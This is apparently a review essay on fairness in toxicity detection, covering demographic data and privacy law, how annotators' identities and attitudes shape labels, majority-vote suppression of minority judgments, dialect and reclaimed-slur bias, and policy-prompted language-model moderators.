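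At the time of the study, the United States had no general federal counterpart to Article 9, and its rules varied by industry. The law required lenders to collect demographic information about mortgage applicants but nearly barred them from collecting it for other credit products. Companies that made hiring software could often obtain the gender and ethnicity categories that employers record on a federal form. They used these to apply the "80% rule", under which a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another group's may indicate discrimination.

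Unlike mortgage lenders, social media companies in the United States had no duty to collect demographic information and no accepted test to apply to it. American developers of toxicity detectors were freer than European ones to ask about race, but they had less reason to do so than mortgage lenders, and no regulator had decided what would count as a fair result.

### Whether law is the main barrier

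Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policy and regulation. Most worked for technology companies and 80% were in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant obstacle. They mainly discussed data about users and customers, so their accounts are better evidence about testing finished products than about recruiting annotators.

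Some of what they said supports the view that privacy law is the main barrier. Companies that collected their own data usually had people's gender and age, which are not special category data, but seldom their race, which is. Many American teams followed European standards because their companies operated in Europe. Legal and privacy staff often turned down proposed bias checks that required new data. A product manager at a social media company described the result: "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

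Yet few participants thought the GDPR ruled out collecting special category data. Their companies generally avoided collecting it because that was safer. A company that measured its errors by race might find discrimination it did not know how to fix, or did not want to pay to fix, and the measurements could become evidence in a lawsuit. Managers also feared bad publicity. One pointed out that users who already distrusted the company would wonder why it wanted to know whether they were Black or white. Other teams had to show that better data would help the company meet its performance targets, and sometimes abandoned the work when they could not.

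Convenience then influenced what the companies tested. A manager in telecommunications said that the team concentrated on gender because it could get no other demographic data. Some researchers found that a product failed for a particular group, and the policy team then asked why they had tested for that group at all. Several participants mentioned hate speech detectors that flagged every text containing the N-word, regardless of whether the writer was Black. A company can discover this error from a few examples, but it needs demographic information about the writers to measure how often the detector silences Black users.

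It is therefore too harsh to call some of these decisions excuses. Lawyers who advise against collecting the data may be right about the company's interests, even if users would be better off with the test. Legal permission would not be enough on its own, either. American companies could already obtain the data in hiring, but practitioners there had other complaints, such as official ethnic categories dating from the 1960s. Andrus and colleagues also warn against simply removing the barriers, because people have good reasons not to trust companies with this information. They recommend involving the people concerned in deciding what to collect and how to use it.

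The argument that law is the main barrier is much weaker for research datasets. Article 9 does not cover age or education, yet of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' review, 102 do not give annotators' age and 117 do not give their education. The law may help explain why only 6 report sexual orientation and 3 political leanings, compared with 33 for age, but that gap could have other causes, such as builders not thinking to ask.

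Privacy law also cannot explain most of the missing target-group labels. Labelling the councillor comment as being about Muslims does not disclose any annotator's religion, and the dataset's builder could do it without asking annotators anything about themselves. A general insult identifies nobody, though a label could raise a privacy problem if the comment named a private individual and revealed that person's faith.

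Law thus matters most when a company wants sensitive information about its users, and much less when a dataset builder recruits willing annotators. Since July 2026, Article 4a has given companies that run toxicity detectors in the EU a clearer legal basis for checking whether the detectors treat groups differently. It does not require them to check, and it does not protect them from lawsuits over what they find. Their response may show how much the law had mattered to them. If few of them use Article 4a, fear of liability, cost or a lack of interest will be a more likely explanation than the GDPR.

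## How annotators' identity changes what they label toxic

Finding ingroup annotators is worth the time and money only if they label comments differently from other annotators. On average they do, but the differences between groups are often small, and an annotator's group is a poor predictor of how that person will judge a particular comment.

### Three pools of annotators, one set of comments

In the most direct test, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw had three separate pools of annotators label the same 25,500 comments. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. All the annotators lived in the United States and were aged 18 to 35. The researchers report using hundreds of annotators but don't say how many were in each pool. Each comment received five ratings from each pool, for a total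 of 382,500 ratings.

The comments came from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments on news articles. A third of the sample mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. To limit the annotators' exposure to abuse, the researchers took only 30% of the sample from comments that Perspective scored above 0.6.

Annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, unsure or not toxic, and answered separate questions about identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Goyal and colleagues compared the pools by their odds of applying each label. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a pool that calls 20% of comments toxic has odds of 0.25. The table gives each minority pool's odds as a multiple of the control pool's. (The researchers report the same ratios the other way up.)

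| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 1.04 would mean the LGBTQ pool called just under 21% toxic. With so many ratings, even a gap of that size is statistically significant. The ratios for threats are larger, but the pools clearly disagreed about threats on only about 0.5% of comments.

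The ratios also mix ingroup and outgroup judgments. They cover all 25,500 comments, so the LGBTQ pool's figure includes its ratings of comments about African Americans and of comments about neither group.

The pools' similar overall averages hid disagreements that cancelled out. On about 12% of comments, each minority pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. The minority pool's rating was higher about as often as it was lower. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two groups of five people from the same pool would also disagree on some comments. Goyal and colleagues did not measure how many. They report that 71% of the heavily disputed comments mentioned an identity, against about 49% of those on which the pools' averages matched. The researchers had chosen two thirds of the sample for mentioning one of the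 two groups, so 71% is only slightly above the sample's average, while 49% is well below it.

### What the pools disputed, and what detectors learned from them

The most disputed comments include examples of both missed and amplified harm. One commenter remarked that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators called this toxic, and none of the five control annotators did. The labels were reversed when another commenter sarcastically predicted that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill, not a terrorist, because he was white.

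The LGBTQ pool produced similar reversals. All five of its annotators labelled a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour as toxic, but no control annotator did. Four of the five control annotators labelled "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but no LGBTQ annotator did. A detector trained only on the control pool's labels would have learned to leave up the insult and remove the expression of concern.

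These examples come from the 100 comments with the widest gaps, so they are extremes. At least one has no obvious connection with the annotators' identity. The LGBTQ pool unanimously objected to a comment about cat parasites and suicide among women, and the control pool did not. Perspective's score was closer to the control pool's verdict in eight of the 12 examples that Goyal and colleagues published.

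The researchers then trained a detector on each pool's labels and tested all three, along with Perspective, on existing test sets. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
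| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| Trained on control labels | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

The detector trained on LGBTQ labels did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, where all three small detectors beat Perspective. The same detector did worst on Civil Comments. Ordinary crowdworkers had supplied the "correct" answers for Civil Comments, so a detector that has learned a minority's judgments loses points wherever those judgments differ from the crowd's. The result therefore does not show that the LGBTQ labels were worse.

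Another test used harmless sentences that name a group. The detector trained on LGBTQ labels was better than the control detector at separating harmless sentences containing "queer", "homosexual" or "Muslim" from toxic sentences without those words. The detector trained on African American labels did better than the control for "Muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Members of one minority are evidently not good substitutes for members of another, so a builder who wants ingroup labels has to match annotators to comments group by group.

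### The same group in different datasets

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) found a much larger difference for LGBTQ annotators. Its 17,280 participants in the United States each rated 20 comments. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. With other characteristics held constant, LGBTQ annotators' odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other annotators. If other annotators flagged 20% of comments, LGBTQ annotators would flag about 29%, compared with the 21% that Goyal's ratio implies.

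Kumar and colleagues found an effect no smaller than Goyal's, even though they did not select comments about LGBTQ people. This may be partly because the two teams treated their annotators differently. Goyal's annotators had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, which probably pulled them towards a shared standard. Kumar's annotators gave their own opinions, on a sample that deliberately favoured comments likely to divide people. If so, screening annotators for "correct" answers may remove some of the differences that the recruitment was meant to capture. Goyal and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving ambiguous examples about the two groups out of their screening questions.

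Neither experiment recorded, for a wide range of groups, whether annotators were judging comments about people like themselves. Giorgi and colleagues could check this in Measuring Hate Speech, which records the traits of both annotators and targets. For 29 traits, they compared annotators who shared the target's trait with others who had labelled the same posts. Their labels differed significantly for 16 traits, and those who shared the trait saw more hate for ten of them and less for six.

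Giorgi and colleagues measured how one-sided each difference was, on a scale from –1 to 1. Most scores were between –0.25 and 0.25, where 0.25 means that ingroup annotators gave the harsher label in 62.5% of disagreements. Transgender, elderly and Mormon annotators differed more strongly from others about posts attacking their own groups, though few of them took part.

The researchers then paired every annotator trait with every target trait. Labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 pairings, or 46%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each annotator has several traits, such as gender, age and religion, and so counts towards many pairings, and because the researchers used a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1). Still, it is good evidence that annotators' backgrounds are related to how they label hate speech.

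The direction in which a group will differ is harder to predict. In Measuring Hate Speech, teenagers and young adults reported less hate than older annotators, but in Kumar's data, young adults were more likely than others to call a comment toxic. Annotators answered different questions about different posts in the two datasets, which may account for the contradiction. A builder cannot simply apply a correction for age from one dataset to another.

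Giorgi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could reproduce these patterns through demographic prompting, which means asking it to answer as a person with stated traits would. Solar, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, relabelled the whole dataset, prompted each time with the original annotator's traits. Its labels differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings. In 36 pairings both the humans and the model showed a difference, but the human and model differences were almost unrelated in direction and strength (a correlation of –0.1). Three other small models did no better. All four are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about human annotators than about what demographic prompting can now do.

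### Racist beliefs and African American English

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their demographics, because two people of the same ethnicity can hold opposite views about racism. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts: five anti-Black posts, five harmless ones in African American English, and five that contained swearwords but attacked nobody. The annotators then answered questions about free speech, racism, tradition, empathy and other topics.

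For the anti-Black posts, annotators' beliefs mattered far more than their race. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the posts less offensive. The correlation was –0.51, so the scale accounts for about 26% of the variation in annotators' average ratings (the correlation squared). Black annotators rated the posts only a little more offensive than white annotators did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. That gap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.10, or 1% of the variation.

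The comparison somewhat overstates how well the belief scale predicts ratings. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts asked, "Where is white history month?" People who agree with a post rarely call it offensive, so the scale and the ratings partly measure the same opinion. In a larger test by Sap and colleagues, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, though more weakly, and annotators' race had no significant effect.

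In the 15-post test, white and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find it more offensive, which would help explain why detectors flag the dialect too often. Politics was a better predictor. In the 571-post test, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more racist than liberals did, and the association was about twice as strong for posts containing a reclaimed form of the N-word.

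Replacing white annotators with Black ones may therefore not be enough to stop a detector from over-flagging African American English. The evidence is limited, since only about 80 Black annotators took part in the 15-post test and not all Black Americans speak the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak it or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. For this purpose, asking annotators which dialects they speak would be more useful than asking their race.

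### Group averages and individual judgments

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) warns against overinterpreting differences between groups. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what one person thinks from their group's average.

Suppose 1,000 Muslim and 1,000 non-Muslim annotators judge the comment about the Muslim councillor, and 55% of the Muslims call it toxic but only 45% of the others do. If the two groups held the same views, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Knowing an annotator's religion would raise the chance of guessing their answer correctly from 50% to 55%, by guessing "toxic" for Muslims and "not toxic" for everyone else. If the figures were 65% and 55% instead, the best guess would be "toxic" for both groups, so knowing the annotator's religion would not help.

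The same ten-point gap can still change a dataset. With the original figures, a majority vote among the 1,000 Muslims would label the comment toxic, while one among the 1,000 non-Muslims would label it harmless. Even a panel of five Muslims would label it toxic 59% of the time, compared with 41% for five non-Muslims. Over thousands of comments, who is on the panel will affect what a detector learns, even though religion barely helps predict any one annotator's answer.

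The experimental evidence from Goyal, Sap and Giorgi that groups label differently matters most to builders who are choosing annotators for a training or test set. Orlikowski's evidence that demographics predict little about labels matters to developers who want to adapt a filter to each user, or to generate the labels of absent annotators from a list of traits.

Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 study used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 annotators from Kumar's data. Their basic model learned to predict each annotator's ratings from that person's other ratings. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators into random groups of the same sizes.

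Grouping annotators by their real demographics did not help the model. For women, its macro F1 score, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. No difference for any group was statistically significant. However, the model already had about 22 ratings from each person, which may have captured any information their demographics could add. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one trait at a time and used comments on all kinds of subjects. They expect demographics to help more when comments concern the annotators' own groups.

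Kumar and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a simpler method. They kept Perspective's scores but changed the threshold above which a comment counted as toxic. Choosing a threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while choosing one for each individual improved it by 86%.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later tested a model on combinations of traits and on annotators it had never encountered. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments about offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, a code number identifying the annotator, or both.

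When the model had been given other judgments by the same annotators, the annotators' traits improved its predictions, but their code numbers improved them much more. Adding traits to the code numbers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, traits gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

The researchers explain this by separating annotators with rare profiles from those with common ones. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those four traits identify her as an ID number would. The improvement came mainly from annotators like her, and traits gave no consistent benefit for annotators who shared a profile with many others. The model had learned to recognise individuals but little about how groups judge text.

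This is strong evidence against generating a new annotator's labels from basic demographics. It is weaker evidence about ingroup annotators, because the model received no information about religion or sexual orientation, and most of the texts were not about the annotators' groups. For example, someone's religion may predict their reaction to a joke about Muslims better than their age and education do.

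Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They gave models fuller profiles of annotators, including politics and sexual orientation, and tested them on Kumar's data and Measuring Hate Speech. Their best model scored 0.725 out of 1 on hate speech, against 0.415 for a text-only model trained on majority votes. On toxicity, the scores were 0.645 and 0.486.

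Two details weaken this result. Zhang and Çöltekin separated training from test data by comment, so nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test had also appeared in training, and the model could again have used detailed profiles to recognize individual annotators. The gain also depended heavily on which language model turned the comments into numbers. With BERT, a standard choice, adding profiles to the text raised the score from 0.698 to 0.708 on hate speech and from 0.593 to 0.629 on toxicity. Testing the same profiles on new annotators would show how much of the improvement comes from demographics.

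### Attitudes and experience of harassment

If demographics predict so little, dataset builders might do better to ask annotators about their attitudes or their experience of abuse. The evidence for asking about attitudes is fairly good. It includes Sap's results on anti-Black posts and a 2024 experiment on sexism and misogyny, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which attitudes related to the subject mattered more than demographics.

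The evidence on annotators' experience of abuse is less clear. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had been harassed were more likely to call comments toxic. People who regularly saw others being attacked were less likely to, with odds 0.78 times those of other annotators, perhaps because they had become used to it. A single question about "experience of online abuse" could therefore mix two opposite effects. Regularly seeing attacks also made less difference to the odds than being LGBTQ did, so these figures do not show that experience predicts labels better than demographics do.

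A dataset builder who excludes everyone with a high score for racist beliefs has largely decided in advance how the remaining annotators will label anti-Black posts, a problem that selecting by demographics mostly avoids. Excluding them may be reasonable if the builder is applying a written policy against racism, but the labels can't then serve as a survey of opinion. Selecting annotators by attitude also doesn't guarantee good labels. Sap and colleagues note that some earlier builders chose annotators for their liberal views, and that researchers still found bias against African American English in some of the datasets built with selected annotators or detailed definitions.

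Annotators recruited from the targeted group are free to disagree with the dataset's builder and with each other. Asking them about their attitudes afterwards, as Sap and colleagues recommend, would help explain those disagreements without deciding beforehand whose judgments count.

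## What detectors learn when annotators' identities are missing

Recruiting a few annotators from a targeted group changes little if the dataset's builder then settles every disagreement by majority vote, because they rarely have enough votes on any one comment to decide its label.

### How a majority vote removes a small group's view

Suppose a builder draws five annotators at random for each comment, from a pool in which 4.5% of people belong to a particular minority. The chance that none of the five belongs to it is 0.955⁵, or 79.4%, so at least one member takes part 20.6% of the time. To win a vote on their own, members need at least three of the five places. The chances of exactly three, four and five members add up as follows:

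10 × 0.045³ × 0.955² + 5 × 0.045⁴ × 0.955 + 0.045⁵ ≈ 0.0009

A group that makes up 13.4% of the annotator pool, roughly the Black share of the US population, takes part more often but still rarely has a majority.

| Group's share of the pool | At least one member among five | Members form a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 20.6% | 0.09% |
| 13.4% | 51% | 1.9% |

A group's members can win a majority vote without being most of the annotators if enough others agree with them, so a fuller calculation includes everyone's opinions. Suppose 80% of Muslims and 20% of other people would call the councillor comment toxic. By majority vote, five Muslim annotators would label it toxic 94% of the time, and five non-Muslims 6% of the time. Five annotators drawn from a pool that is 4.5% Muslim would do so only 8% of the time. If the pool were 13.4% Muslim, the figure would be 14%.

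Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the problem worse, because a larger vote follows the pool's overall opinion more closely. If 25 annotators label each comment and 4.5% of the pool is Muslim, at least one Muslim takes part 68% of the time, but the majority calls the comment toxic only about 0.1% of the time. Muslims are outvoted just as reliably when they are less likely than others to object. If only 20% of Muslims but 80% of other people object to a joke, a majority of five random annotators from this pool will label it toxic 92% of the time.

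### From skewed labels to missed abuse

The problem persists even when a detector is trained on thousands of such labels. Careless errors fall on all kinds of comments, so they largely cancel out. But a majority that does not recognise a coded insult tends to mislabel it every time, and each new example trains the detector more firmly to treat the insult as harmless. Balayn (2018), in *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*, found this bias towards majority opinion in models that predict toxicity. Adapted models treated minority opinions more fairly when Balayn trained them on each annotator's separate labels and on information about the annotators.

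Abuse that annotators miss is hard to count because the labels don't record it. In *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022) looked for indirect evidence. They searched for terms from a specialist vocabulary in 18,948 comments that annotators had not linked to gender or sexual orientation, and found 575 (3%) that appeared to mention these subjects. One commenter had complained of "Nazi pansies", and none of the four annotators connected "pansy", an old insult for gay men, with sexual orientation.

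The example shows how four annotators can miss an insult they don't recognise, but the 3% is not a rate of missed abuse. The labels recorded which groups a comment mentioned, not whether it was toxic, and an early version of the search also matched the word "serve" in a remark about Black members of Congress.

### African American English

Researchers have studied the opposite error, flagging harmless comments, for longer. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that tweets with features of African American English were more likely to have toxic labels in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets repeated the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson,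 Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them, so one careless labelling project cannot explain the bias.

Part of the cause is what annotators knew about the text. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its probable dialect, which a speaker of that dialect would recognize without being told.

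The bias persisted after researchers discovered it. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open detector, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios do not measure how many additional harmless comments a website would remove, which depends on its removal threshold.

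### Social stereotypes in the labels

A detector can also learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for links to stereotypes in annotators' individual judgments, in the combined labels and in the finished model.

In the first stage, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. They then labelled 56 posts about these groups from the social network Gab. For each extra point that participants gave a group for intelligence, on an eight-point scale, they applied 3% more hate labels to posts about it, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants fell by about 25%. The other three traits, which the researchers combined into a measure of warmth, made no significant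 difference.

The second study used 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained annotators had already labelled. The researchers measured stereotypes in language by how closely a statistical model of Wikipedia text associates a group's name with words for competence. Annotators again disagreed more over posts about groups with low competence scores. But they also labelled posts about these groups hateful by majority vote more often, the opposite of what the first study's results would suggest. The researchers suggest that the annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, were especially alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users attack these groups more.

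Finally, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab labels, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged more posts about groups with low scores for competence and warmth. The classifier based on the language model BERT flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" and hardly any that mentioned "Buddhist". The hate speech that the classifiers missed followed no consistent pattern.

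These results do not establish that annotators' prejudices caused the errors. If Gab users attack a group often, its name will appear mostly in hateful posts, and a classifier will learn to associate the name with hate even if every label is correct. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers need labels from different kinds of annotators on the same posts.

### ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* provides such labels. Suvarna and colleagues began with 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text about minorities. They had GPT-4o write a hostile and a friendly online conversation around each statement and kept the 4,302 convincing ones, which brought the total to 6,822 posts. They hired 828 annotators through the recruitment site Prolific and collected about 40,000 ratings from 1 to 5, counting scores above 3 as toxic.

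Ingroup and outgroup annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and the direction of disagreement depended on the group being discussed. Outgroup annotators over-flagged posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women and Jewish people. They more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. The two errors were roughly balanced for Latino, Mexican and Muslim targets. Developers therefore cannot correct for absent ingroup annotators by making a detector stricter or more lenient about minorities in general. A stricter detector would catch more of the abuse that outsiders overlook in posts about Asian people, but would also remove even more harmless posts about Black people.

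Some of the 27.5% may reflect chance rather than group identity, because each side had only three annotators per post. If 60% of a group finds a post toxic, two panels of three from that group will reach opposite majorities 46% of the time. Suvarna and colleagues did not hire a second ingroup panel to measure this effect. But chance alone would not consistently push one side's ratings higher, so the direction of the differences is better evidence of the influence of group identity than the total.

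The wording of the question may also have affected the ratings. Annotators rated how toxic a post was to the target group, so outgroup annotators had to imagine other people's reactions. This may have encouraged them to take offence on others' behalf, and the more usual question, "Is this toxic?", might lead them to amplify the harm less.

The researchers then tested existing detectors against the ingroup labels. Three dedicated moderation tools (Perspective, OpenAI Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3) averaged 63.6% accuracy. The researchers' small Llama model, fine-tuned on ingroup labels, did 5.5 percentage points better than o4-mini, the best model without this training. On the posts with conversations, its lead over the best of the other models grew to 9 points. But the fine-tuned model did worse than o4-mini on posts about Black people and worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts about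 Latino people.

Perspective and OpenAI Moderation failed mainly by missing abuse. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic posts caught with the share of flags that are correct, were 20.6 and 32.2 out of 100. If about 40% of the test posts were toxic, as in the whole dataset, Perspective caught only about 36 of 268 toxic posts and OpenAI Moderation about 58.

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that such tools do badly because their developers relied too much on outgroup labels. That explanation fits poorly with the paper's own data, in which outgroup annotators flagged too much while these two tools flagged too little. The implicit style of ToxiGen's statements is a likelier cause, because a tool that depends on slurs and swearwords will find few in them. The clearest measure of what annotators' identity contributes is the 2.9-point gap between the models trained on ingroup and outgroup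 labels. That is about 19 of the 669 test posts, and some of the gap could be due to chance.

The dataset has limits beyond its machine-written posts and US-only annotators. Agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the target group (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The ingroup annotators were also not a cross-section of their communities. For example, 90% of the Jewish annotators were men, and 93% of the women who labelled posts about women were Christian.

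### Reclaimed slurs

How annotators label a reclaimed slur depends on who they imagine is speaking. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women to judge 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) or the b-word. For each post, annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the author belonged to the group, and then if the author did not.

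The table shows the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the share of annotators who would report a post and Perspective's identity attack score for that post.

| Word | If the author is in the group | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores matched the annotators' views on the n-word only if we assume that no Black person wrote the posts. It scored every post containing the word at least 0.40. Because its scores are not true probabilities, the size of each gap means little, but the difference between 0.42 and 0.14 is hard to dismiss.

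The annotators also disagreed with each other. Only six to nine people labelled the posts for each word, and their agreement (alpha) did not exceed 0.33 on any question. One annotator might recognise a song lyric where another saw an insult. For the n-word, they agreed no better than chance on whether a use was reclaimed.

In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on the same posts, four general and four specialised for moderation. Their agreement with the annotators' majority verdict was poor, with a kappa between –0.10 and 0.30, and nearly every model scored below zero on the n-word. The n-word result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because a majority verdict is partly arbitrary when annotators agree only at chance level. Another Black annotator might also have scored close to zero.

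WildGuard, a specialised model, failed more clearly. It flagged every reclaimed use of all three words, though its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. The general models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are well behind those of late 2026.

### Whether a written policy makes identity irrelevant

Much of this evidence comes from annotators who had brief instructions or none. A platform could reasonably reply that it has a detailed policy and needs people to apply it, whoever they are. Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines can bring annotators close to agreement, which leaves little dissent for a majority vote to suppress.

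*Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) makes a philosophical argument that seems to support the same conclusion. It distinguishes hate from offence, which is a personal experience whose strength only the person feeling it can report. Hate draws on stereotypes that a society shares, so whether a statement expresses one depends on the culture, not the individual reader. On this view, a survey of annotators could measure offence but could not settle what is racist, and someone building a detector would seem to need a sound definition more than a diverse pool of annotators.

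Cercas Curry and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that if toxicity is something to be recognised, some people are better placed to recognise it. Many readers would not notice a stereotype in a compliment, such as the claim that Asians are high achievers or that women need protection. They cite a 2021 study in which white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism, and they argue that no guideline can replace a lifetime of experience. They recommend recruiting people with relevant experience and letting annotators say when they lack it. On this account, ingroup annotators are experts whose dissent can outweigh a majority.

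Ingroup annotators did not agree closely with one another in either *ModelCitizens* or the study of reclaimed slurs, which suggests that experience does not, as a general rule, make them experts on whether a statement is hateful. Some of them may still notice what outsiders miss, so an ingroup annotator's objection is a good reason to look at a comment again, but one person's objection should not decide the label.

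Even when annotators following a policy agree closely, they can be making the same mistake. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report that the 18 Gab annotators had studied a coding manual and passed a test of about thirty messages, but still disagreed more about some groups than others, in line with stereotypes. Röttger and colleagues likewise accept that implicit biases may persist despite explicit guidance.

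Language models that receive a policy in their instructions have a similar difficulty. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, four models improved and two got worse. One of the four, Google's ShieldGemma, improved after they added a sentence saying reclaimed language was allowed. Its average estimate of the probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more lenient towards real abuse.

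Two models can also make different decisions about the same text. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. People who judged which model's decision was better agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of 0.27), though selecting for disagreement meant that they saw the harder cases.

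*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) reports a more basic failure, in which models keep their old decisions after the policy changes. Under a more permissive hate speech policy, Llama 3.1 8B reversed only 51% of its earlier removals and Mistral 7B reversed 73%. The test overstates the problem because it counted every earlier removal as a conflict with the new policy. The models were right to keep some of those removals, since the new policy still banned explicit dehumanisation.

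A more promising approach is to add the exceptions that a policy leaves out. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) had a language model study its errors on 240 to 480 labelled examples and write extra rules, leaving the official policy unchanged. Under these rules, exceptions are checked before violations. On two hate speech datasets and one of unfair contract terms, the rules cut false positive rates for protected groups and other special cases by up to 24.1 percentage points.

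With this method, a platform needs fewer labels, but each label has more influence. The annotators who labelled those few hundred examples determine which comments the model learns to treat as exceptions. If most of them mistook a community's jokes for hatred, the new rules would contain no exception for the jokes. The false positive rate would not show that it was missing, because the rate is calculated only from comments that the same annotators labelled harmless.

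## What cannot be tested when target groups are not labelled

A platform can find out whether its detector fails a particular group only if it knows which test comments attack that group. Otherwise it has to rely on overall recall, which barely changes when a detector fails a small group.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 toxic comments, of which 50 (5%) attack Muslims. A detector flags 900 comments, so its overall recall is 90%. But it flags only 25 of the 50 attacks on Muslims (50%), compared with 875 of the other 950 comments (92%). With the same results on the other comments, its overall recall would be 87.5% if it missed every attack on Muslims and 92.5% if it caught them all.

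A developer who compares overall scores can therefore pick the detector that works worse for a minority. A second detector that catches 88% of attacks on every group would score two points lower overall than the first, although it would miss only 6 of the 50 attacks on Muslims instead of 25.

Without target labels, a tester could estimate recall on attacks against Muslims by searching the toxic comments for the word "Muslim". But attacks that name their target are probably easier to detect than the rest, so the estimate would tend to be too high.

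### Measures that compare groups

The equal opportunity gap is the highest recall for any group minus the lowest. In the example, it is 42 points if everyone other than Muslims counts as one group. Gupta and colleagues report that a real model caught 61% of hateful posts about Black people but only 32% of those about Asian people. These were the highest and lowest figures among four ethnic groups, so the gap was 29 points.

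The gap in recall between groups is calculated only from toxic comments, so it does not count harmless comments that a detector wrongly deletes. A detector that deleted every comment about Muslims would have perfect recall for that group. A developer can also close the gap by lowering recall for the groups where it is highest. The gap therefore means little without each group's recall and false positive rate.

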